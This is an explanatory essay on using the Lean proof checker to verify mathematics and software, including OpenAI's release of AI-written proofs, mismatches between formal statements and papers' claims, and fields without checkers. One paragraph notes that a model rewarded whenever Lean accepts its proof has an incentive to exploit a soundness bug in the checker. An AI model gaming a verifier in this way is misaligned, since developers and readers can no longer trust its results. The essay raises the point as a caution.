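The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) uses the term "trust bottleneck" for the problem Lean addresses, which is that no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on. Even the author of a proof may want a second check. The mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own theorems in 2020 because he still had small doubts about the proof, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

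Formal checking used to take too much work for most research. In 2025, Ma and colleagues called automatic translation into formal languages brittle and extremely challenging. By November 2026, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* offered instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, covering 372 mathematics problems. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% came with some Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

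Lean would catch a sign error like this in any argument that the code fully covered. But the withdrawals are weak evidence that the papers with code are more reliable, since all three resulted from one error and more than half of the papers had no code. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

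### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had yet confirmed that match for OpenAI's results. A month later, Xena reported that nobody had systematically run the tests it recommends for AI-written code.

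In some cases, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. The Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that this was true of about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

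A formal statement can also mean something different from the ordinary sentence it resembles. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement that a − b is never negative is therefore easy to prove in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic. A reader has to know such conventions and check any new definitions the statement uses.

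The same problem arises in software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that an AI converted zlib, a program for compressing data, into Lean and proved it correct. The theorem shows that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, provided the data take up less than about a gigabyte. Someone has to decide whether this limit matters. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the compressed data will be smaller, so two programs that left their input unchanged would satisfy a statement of this kind.

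Formal checking therefore changes the expertise that developers need. Nobody has to follow every step of the proof, but someone still has to check the statement being proved. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but checking it requires knowing both the subject and the formal language well enough to notice a misplaced condition. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcome AI's help with large-scale formalisation but warn that a poor effort would probably do "lasting damage".

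The checker can also have faults. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, which could let it accept an invalid proof. A person writing an honest proof is unlikely to run into such a bug, but a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof has an incentive to exploit one. Developers should therefore be more careful when they use Lean for training than when they use it to check a colleague's work.

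A formal check also doesn't show whether a proof explains anything. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and expected that people would need time to produce enlightening versions. The commentator also said that a colleague had asked Claude to rewrite one of the papers and got a better-written version. Developers may therefore be able to reward correctness with a checker and reward clarity separately, but people, or a grader that imitates them, still have to judge clarity.

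### Subjects without a checker

A program can check an argument only if someone has written down the premises and the rules of inference exactly. Mathematicians can do this for whole proofs, but in most other subjects it is possible only for parts of an argument.

| Subject | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the statement matches the claim, and whether the proof explains it |
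| Software | Whether code meets a formal specification | Whether the specification covers what users need |
| Eligibility rules | Whether a decision follows from coded rules and given facts | Whether the facts are right and the code matches the law |
| Medicine | Dose calculations and conflicts with listed drugs | Whether the evidence applies to this patient, and which risks are worth taking |
| Contested law, policy, therapy and ethics | Arithmetic, quotations and some contradictions | Nearly all of the argument |

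In the last two rows, a developer can still use an AI grader, but the grader needs expert marks to imitate or expert criteria to apply. A grader's agreement with experts on olympiad proofs is weak evidence that it would judge a diagnosis or a reply to someone in distress well. When experts disagree, as the three psychiatrists did, the developer also has to choose which of them the grader should imitate.

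Even where the rules are exact, people may have to decide how they apply. In the housing case, a program can confirm that owning a suitable home disqualifies the family, but someone has to look at the home and decide whether it is fit to live in.
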